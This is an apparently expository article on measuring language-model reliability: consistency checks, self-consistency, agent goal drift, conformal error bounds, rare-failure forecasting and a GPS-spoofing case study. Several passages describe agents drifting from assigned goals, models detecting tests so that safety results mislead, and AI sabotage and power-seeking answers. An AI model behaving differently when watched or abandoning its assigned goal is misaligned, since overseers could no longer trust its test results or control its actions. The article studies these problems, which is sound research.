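Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Few people could say whether a particular rating is right, but a position without pawns or castling should get the same rating when the board is rotated or reflected. Among 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning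 at 68 per cent, but its estimate fell to zero after the move it had recommended.

Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 7. When the researchers deliberately searched for positions with large disagreements, they found up to nine times as many severe failures as they did with random sampling. A model with a low failure rate on random questions can therefore still make serious errors.

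The team then asked two OpenAI models to forecast events and quantities, scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
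| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, to equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. The high failure rate is partly due to a stricter threshold. The team measured each violation as the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

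Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced strong violations of the first rule from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. But violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent for reworded questions and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent for Bayes' rule. An improvement on one check is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more consistent overall.

To test legal decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A separate model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. This model reversed half of its findings of no violation when the researchers reworded the fact it weighted most heavily.

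### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

If a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, someone betting at the odds they imply can profit whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, which puts ten different checks on one scale.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, for a total of 1.1. In the scoring system the team uses, a trader can replace each probability p with a new one, p′. For each replacement, the trader earns ln(p′/p) if the event it refers to happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The trader's best choice is to move the event to about 0.4495 and its opposite to about 0.5505.

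| Outcome | Earned on the event | Earned on its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.106 | +0.117 | about 0.010 |
| The event does not happen | +0.096 | −0.086 | about 0.010 |

For a forecast a for the event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The team counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. The profit is larger because the forecasts imply probabilities of 1 and 11 per cent for the same unlikely event, a large relative disagreement.

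The researchers compared these scores with the forecasters' accuracy once the outcomes were known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Across forecasters, the overall inconsistency score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles.

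The correlation with the Brier score varied widely between checks. It was 0.92 and 0.71 for the check that the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equals the probability that both happen. For the check on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. A forecaster that always answered 50 per cent would pass this simpler check but fail the one on joint probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

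These correlations compare a small number of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, the team adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

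### Current models

Many models now do better on simple consistency checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models scored very well on two of them, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. But Yuan and colleagues found large contradictions when GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 0.22 on average (root mean square). The separate searches may explain part of this error, since two forecasts can rest on different evidence.

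Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of improving the forecasts. The table gives the change in the Brier score and in the inconsistency of forecasts that should add up to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest changes that remove all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
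| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, but without rewarding consistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |

The second method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. In the last two rows, rewarding consistency greatly reduced the contradictions but did not significantly change accuracy. The reasoning mattered more, since without it the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7 per cent.

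Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on a harder relation, the law of total probability. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

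0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. Potash measures the difference, which it also calls a residual, in log-odds. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average residual, 0.08, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, 0.37.

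Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate contradictions that persisted from those that varied with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average residual of 0.26. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's had a larger persistent part, which averaging would not remove.

Within every model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But the most consistent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was still wrong by an average of 0.34, about four times its average residual. Part of that error comes from questions that used words such as "usually", which a model could reasonably convert into a different number from the one Potash intended. When the two estimates disagreed strongly, the calculated one was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only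 28 per cent for Haiku, so no single rule for choosing between them would suit every model.

### Asking the same question many times

Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In a method called self-consistency, a program takes the most common answer, and developers often treat the share of answers that match it as a measure of confidence.

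In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts correctness. Students on a graduate computer science course submitted 53 sets of runs in which OpenAI models answered each question 50 times, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

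GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main study, was the most misleading on the science questions. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The equivalent error rate was 28 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was asked to reason step by step. On 28 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, although a few of the questions may have had incorrect answer keys.

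Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all the orders for only 35 per cent of the questions. Its answers could therefore agree closely when the options were in one order and change when they were in another.

Another small test suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 per cent agreement on 88 per cent of 48 science questions and was wrong on 36 per cent of those. All of these models are older than the ones Potash tested, so the error rates may not apply to current models. Agreement was still useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping once the answers converged used 60 per cent fewer samples with the same error rate.

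Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can express the same idea in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by measuring how much the meanings vary. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested, a program collects five answers and uses a second model to group those that imply each other. It then calculates

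semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all five mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. It is much weaker against errors that a model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.58, slightly better than chance. *HACK* (2025) also found false answers with high certainty, and more of them when the models' answers were less random.

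Asking a question in several wordings and comparing the answers can expose some errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. If a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, comparing the answers won't expose the error.

Outside evidence can settle such cases. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), entropy was a misleading signal on questions about citations, so checking a citation requires looking it up.

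### Agents that drift from their goals

Researchers can also test whether a model working as an agent over many steps keeps to the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models buy and sell stocks for a simulated investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Some stocks suited this goal and others suited a competing one, such as maximising profit. News articles and emails then pushed the model towards the competing goal without ordering it to change.

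The team measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents firmly to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

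Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell those left over from the temporary goal. The other models also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. In most cases, the agents drifted much less when the team replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. They drifted more when the team replaced only their earlier replies with random strings. But most of the correlations supporting the copying explanation were not statistically significant. When the team asked the agents to state their goals at the end, their answers generally matched the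 measured drift. These agents were therefore not hiding a goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect an agent that was.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Under the original pressure, all of them drifted very little over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued its pattern. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The models that continued the pattern were acting consistently with a record that had already departed from the goal.

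Drift is harder to detect in less clear-cut tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to drift building up through actions that each look plausible. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no accepted criterion for telling drift from reasonable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. A single score can also combine different problems. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose goal has dropped out of its working text from one that still has the goal in its text but has lost track of what the goal refers to.

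### Comparing answers with answers, or with facts

The published checks differ in what they compare an answer with, and this determines which errors they can miss.

| Check | What it compares the answer with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relations | The model's answers to related questions | A coherent set of wrong answers |
| Self-consistency and semantic entropy | The model's other answers to the same question | A mistake that the model repeats |
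| Drift from a baseline run | The model's own behaviour without pressure | A bias already present in the baseline |
| Drift from the assigned goal | The stocks known to suit that goal | A bias that doesn't affect which stocks the agent holds |
| Brier score | What happened | Errors in forecasts of events not yet decided |
| Looking up a citation | The published record | Errors in claims that the record doesn't cover |

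The two ways of measuring drift can give very different results. Suppose an agent puts 60 per cent of its money into suitable stocks and 40 per cent into unsuitable ones, both in the baseline run and under pressure. Arike and colleagues' score would be zero because the agent's behaviour did not change. Menon and colleagues compare the holdings directly with the goal:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) ÷ total budget

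This gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The second score can detect a bias that was there from the start, but only because the researchers know which stocks suit the goal.

Checking a model's answers against outside facts is often expensive or slow. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from questions about events due to be decided by 2028. Researchers can already use these checks to look for contradictions in a model's forecasts, but they can't measure the forecasts' accuracy until the events are decided.

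## Putting a guaranteed error bound on a language model

Developers can check a sample of answers against outside facts and use the results to set a limit on how often later answers will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a general method for doing this, is the closest published counterpart to a protection level for text. It works with any model and makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. However, the limit holds only if new cases resemble the sample, and guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a very large sample.

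### Conformal prediction

The method is easiest to understand when the output is a position. *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (Zhou, Peng and Long, 2025) applies it to neural networks that locate a device indoors from radio signal strengths. Suppose an engineer tests such a network at 99 known locations that were not in its training data. The engineer wants a circle drawn around each new estimate to contain the true position at least 90 per cent of the time.

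The engineer first gives each test location a score, which here is the distance between the estimate and the true position. The next step is to sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 locations and a failure rate of 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 metres, every new estimate gets a circle with a radius of 4 metres.

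The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any set of results. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the circle contains the true position. Zhou and colleagues point out that exchangeability can fail indoors because furniture and crowds change the signals, different devices measure them differently, and successive positions along a walk are related.

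### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

An answer that claims less is more likely to be correct, just as a larger error circle is more likely to contain the true position. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) used this idea to apply conformal prediction to GPT-4. The model wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. It then wrote five more answers to the same question and scored each claim by how many of them contained it. The program removed every claim that scored below a threshold.

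To set the threshold, the researchers checked the claims in 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. If an answer has claims scoring 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the one scoring 2 is false, the threshold must be above 2. With 50 answers and a target of 80 per cent, the formula selects the 41st smallest of these thresholds.

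The table gives approximate results. An answer counts as correct only if none of its remaining claims is false or unverifiable.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Google search questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The scores come from repeated answers, so a misconception that GPT-4 repeats gets a high score, as it does with self-consistency. The hand-checked answers correct for this. If they contain many false claims with high scores, the threshold rises until enough of the answers have no false claims left. A poor scoring method therefore doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it causes more true claims to be removed.

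The guarantee holds on average over the samples the researchers might have drawn, so any one sample can give a threshold that is too low. With 50 answers and a target of 80 per cent, the true rate has about a one in six chance of being below 75 per cent. Larger samples are more dependable. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90 per cent, the true rate is between 88 and 92 per cent about 96 per cent of the time, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

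An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given reference texts and found that high targets often left nothing useful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to preserve more of the content by sampling answers that already have high confidence scores, instead of deleting claims from a finished answer. Sampling stayed close to the target and produced more useful answers than filtering did, especially when the claims depended on each other.

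### When conditions change after calibration

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when new answers don't resemble the checked ones. They set thresholds for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and were less reliable with other models.

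In another test, the researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. In practice, a developer would not know how many to add.

Even a change in how a developer runs the same model can matter. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two common settings on eight small models. Quantization stores the network's values less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and conformal prediction selected a set of options for each that should contain the right one 90 per cent of the time.

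When the settings matched those used in calibration, the sets contained the right option 90.2 per cent of the time. With the same questions and trained models but different settings, the average fell to 63.9 per cent, and the worst combination gave 50.8 per cent.

Lowering a model's temperature can remove the right option from the prediction set without changing how the model ranks the options. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is right. If an option's score is one minus its probability, and the set includes every option that scores 0.75 or less, the right option is included with a score of 0.7. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the right option now scores 0.80 and drops out of the set.

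The effect varied between models and datasets, and in some cases the sets contained the right option more often than the target required, so no fixed correction would work. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every combination of settings and use the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee for each combination but makes the sets larger. The guarantee covers only the combinations used in calibration, just as a receiver's guarantee covers only the faults on its list. Other methods, such as the one in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), address questions from a different domain.

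### How many examples a bound needs

Conformal prediction with n examples can't give a useful bound for a failure rate below 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples and a permitted failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores. By convention, the missing score is infinite, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. The target is then met only by giving a position a circle of unlimited size or removing every claim from an answer.

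Developers can also test a model and count its failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p shows that, if no failures are seen, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to establish | Smallest sample for conformal prediction | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence |
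|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | About 30 million |

The error bound in the last row is half the integrity risk that aviation permits for an LPV-200 approach. If a person needed five minutes to check each answer, checking 10 million would take more than 400 years of full-time work. Testing without failures takes about three times as many examples as the conformal method because it gives 95 per cent confidence in the result from one particular sample, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over samples.

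Some methods need even more trials. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can be from the true average. After 299 trials without a failure, it gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about 7 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

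Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change a tester's estimate of a model's harm rate. Suppose the tester initially thinks rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent are equally likely. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44 per cent. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests against this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare ones.

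Better-targeted tests can partly make up for a small number of tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of testers can get a harmful answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful answer in a test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its results would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

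The bounds also rely on assumptions that the trials don't test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes this point about certificates that bound the probability that an agent completes a dangerous task within a certain number of attempts. Changing the assumptions can change the certified bound substantially.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers can sometimes get more information from a small sample by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that each query produces a particular bad output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest in a sample tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

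Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the bad output once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The exponent would then be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the riskiest query would produce the bad output about once in 460 attempts and once in 60, respectively. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

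They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

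The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

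The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Users who adapt their requests to the model would break this assumption. The forecasts extend to at most a thousand times as many queries as were tested, and models in public use can receive billions a day. The researchers expect the trend to continue beyond that range but have not tested it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the chance of a harmful answer to a single query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

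To avoid so much sampling, the team altered the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 5 from the altered one, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 0.0005 of an answer. 500 samples were then enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording was not designed to cause harm, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting the probability for another.

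Estimates for even rarer events are hard to validate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) compared its estimates with direct sampling and found that the two agreed closely where both were possible. It makes no claim about the accuracy of its estimates for much smaller probabilities.

### How navigation reaches one in ten million

Navigation engineers can avoid running 30 million trials by multiplying two larger probabilities: the chance of a satellite failure, about 1 in 10,000 per hour, and the chance that the receiver misses it, 1 in 1,000. Even if they had to establish both by testing, about 30,000 hours without a failure and 3,000 simulated failures without a miss would be enough.

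An equivalent calculation for a language model would need a list of the ways the model can go wrong, the rate at which each occurs, and a check that catches each one with a known probability.

Conformal prediction doesn't need such a list, because it covers every cause of error in the sample, including causes nobody has identified, as long as they remain about as common when the model is in use. It therefore suits ordinary mistakes, which are frequent enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred answers. For example, a developer who wants 90 per cent of a model's summaries to be free of false claims can get a meaningful guarantee this way.

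### Bounds and hidden objectives

A hidden objective could break the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses systems that behave badly only under conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. This can happen without deception, as when engineers test a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and a customer lives where it snows.

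Suppose it snows on one in 100,000 test drives, and the car fails whenever it snows. In that case, 10,000 test drives have about a 90 per cent chance of including no snow. If none of those drives failed, the results would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03 per cent, but a customer who drives in snow half the time would see a failure rate of 50 per cent. Srivastava proves that no method of analysing the test results can solve this problem, because safe and unsafe systems usually produce the same results when the tests are unlikely to include the dangerous condition.

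A language model could behave in this way if it could tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models can detect contexts that look like tests, with a measurable effect on safety. Six ways of measuring this ability gave largely unrelated results, so no single figure shows how far a model's test results can be trusted. More tests of the same kind may not help because, as Kaur notes, if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, the results all depend on that strategy and are not independent evidence.

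Averages can also hide failures concentrated in a few cases. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* found that answers produced with Mohri and Hashimoto's method were much less likely to be correct on under-represented subjects. For example, if answers are correct 94 per cent of the time on common subjects and 14 per cent of the time on rare ones, and rare subjects make up 5 per cent of questions, the overall rate is 90 per cent. Pasche and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to guarantee the target rate for every individual case without further assumptions. A purchasing assistant that favoured one supplier only on the largest 1 per cent of contracts could meet a 99 per cent target while biasing decisions about much of the spending.

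All these methods also need someone to recognise a failure, so a bound won't cover a bias that shows only across many individually acceptable answers.

A bound on the average error rate can still limit deliberate harm if the harm requires many bad actions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI system that might sabotage research. It assumes that every error is as damaging as possible, then argues that a few errors would not be enough for sabotage. Suppose a system performs 1,000 tasks with an average error rate of 1 in 1,000, and sabotage would take at least 20 bad actions. The expected number of errors is one, so the probability of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, even if the system chooses when to make them. The calculation doesn't require the errors to be independent, but the average error rate has to hold in actual use as well as in tests.

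## A yacht steered off course by false GPS signals

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to move a 65-metre yacht about 700 metres off its intended track. The navigation equipment raised no alarm, and the electronic chart showed the yacht following its planned line. The captain had agreed to the experiment, which tested whether the checks on a well-equipped ship would detect a deliberate error.

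### The experiment

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, was presenting his research that March when he met Andrew Schofield, the yacht's captain. Schofield realised that his ship might be vulnerable and invited the team aboard, according to The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht's GPS system* (2013). The yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, was sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, the graduate students Jahshan Bhatti and Ken Pesyna began transmitting false GPS signals from the upper deck, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). Bhatti and Humphreys' *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017) gives the technical account.

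The false positions made the yacht appear to drift slowly to one side, and the crew corrected for a drift that had not happened. If the chart shows a ship 50 metres left of its planned route when it is actually on the route, steering 50 metres to the right takes the ship off the route while the chart shows it back on.

Bhatti and Humphreys first introduced a false drift of 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot, until the yacht was 200 metres off its track. They then raised the drift to 2 metres per second until the yacht was 700 metres off, and held the yacht on a parallel track. At those rates, the first stage would take about seven minutes and the second about four. Throughout, the captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line.

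Humphreys said that everyone aboard could feel the ship turn, and its wake was visibly curved. But the crew had ordered the turns themselves, so the turns did not alert them to the false signals. Although the captain and crew knew about the test in advance, the changes of course were too subtle for them to detect with no land in sight, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*.

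### Why a second GPS unit did not help

Ships normally carry a spare GPS unit in case the first one fails. The false signals reached both of the yacht's GPS antennas, so comparing the two units would not have exposed the deception. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks the satellite signals against each other, also misses the deception if all the counterfeit signals fit a single false position.

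Other equipment on a ship's bridge depends on GPS. The transponder broadcasts the GPS position to nearby ships, and a satellite compass calculates the ship's heading from GPS signals. Some radars use GPS to keep land still on the screen, so spoofing can make a coastline appear to move.

A crew can compare GPS with several instruments that hardly depend on it, including the gyrocompass, the echo sounder and the speed log, which measures the ship's speed through the water. Bhatti and Humphreys think matching radar echoes to charted coastlines and buoys would help considerably. However, ship radar can detect the shore from at most about 20 kilometres away, and the yacht was more than twice that far out. Even near land, tides, coarse charts and measurement errors often cause mismatches, so many crews don't make the comparison or wouldn't trust the result.

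### Dead reckoning and ocean currents

Far from land, the main check on GPS is dead reckoning from the ship's heading and speed. A ship heading due north at 15 knots should be 15 nautical miles further north after an hour. If GPS also puts it 1,800 metres to the east, either the GPS position is wrong or something has pushed the ship sideways at 0.5 metres per second.

Wind and currents push ships sideways all the time. The yacht had no instrument for measuring them directly, so the crew inferred their effect from the difference between the GPS position and the dead-reckoned one, which is standard practice. A slow false drift in the GPS position therefore looked like a current, and the crew could not use their estimate of the current to test GPS because it came from GPS.

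An automatic check needs to know how large a difference a real current could cause. Bhatti and Humphreys' detector uses a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the next position and keeps track of how uncertain the prediction is. The difference between the new measurement and the prediction is called the innovation:

innovation = GPS position − predicted position

The detector divides each of the north–south and east–west parts of the innovation by its expected standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. This is the same kind of test used on satellite residuals, but it compares GPS with other instruments instead of comparing satellites with each other.

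The threshold depends on how often the crew will tolerate a false alarm. If they accept one a month and the system checks every 250 seconds, only about one check in 10,400 may give a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 18.5. An innovation in one direction must exceed 4.3 standard deviations to trigger the alarm. In the researchers' model, ordinary currents and GPS noise give a standard deviation of about 40 metres over 250 seconds, so the difference must be roughly 170 metres. A false drift of 0.5 metres per second adds only 125 metres in that time, which is too little to trigger the alarm on its own.

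### How often to check

The detector bases each prediction largely on the last GPS position it accepted, so each check detects mainly the error added since the previous one. With a check every 10 seconds, a false drift of 0.5 metres per second would add 5 metres between checks, less than the 6 metres of noise that the researchers assume in a GPS position.

Waiting longer makes a steady drift easier to detect. Changing currents partly cancel out, so their effect grows roughly with the square root of time, while a steady drift grows in proportion to time. Over 100 minutes, the currents in the model typically move a ship about 300 metres, compared with 3,000 metres for the false drift. But if the detector waits too long, the ship can pass the alert limit before the next check.

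Bhatti and Humphreys chose the interval between checks that gave the lowest risk against the worst attack in a range of plausible speeds. For an alert limit of 3 kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the worst attack still had a 67 per cent chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected. At the slowest speed, 0.1 metres per second, the false drift adds 600 metres between checks. By their model, each check has about a 9 per cent chance of detecting this, and the ship undergoes about five checks before it reaches the limit. At the fastest speed, 1 metre per second, the ship reaches the limit in 50 minutes, so about half of the attacks would succeed before any check took place.

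The result depends heavily on how much room the ship has. With an alert limit of 7 kilometres or more, the risk was close to zero. For the yacht, the researchers set the limit at 200 metres to imitate a harbour approach between underwater hazards. At that limit, the best interval was about 250 seconds, and the risk from the worst attack was 90 per cent.

After the voyage, the researchers ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data five times, starting the checks at a different time in each run. No run caught the first stage before the yacht was 200 metres off course, but four caught the faster second stage before it was 700 metres off. In theory, the detector should have missed an attack like the second stage less than 1 per cent of the time, but that prediction assumed a constant speed, and the researchers had changed the speed partway through. All five runs also used the same recording,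 so they are weak evidence of how often the detector would work on other voyages. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the team had to assume a steady 15 knots.

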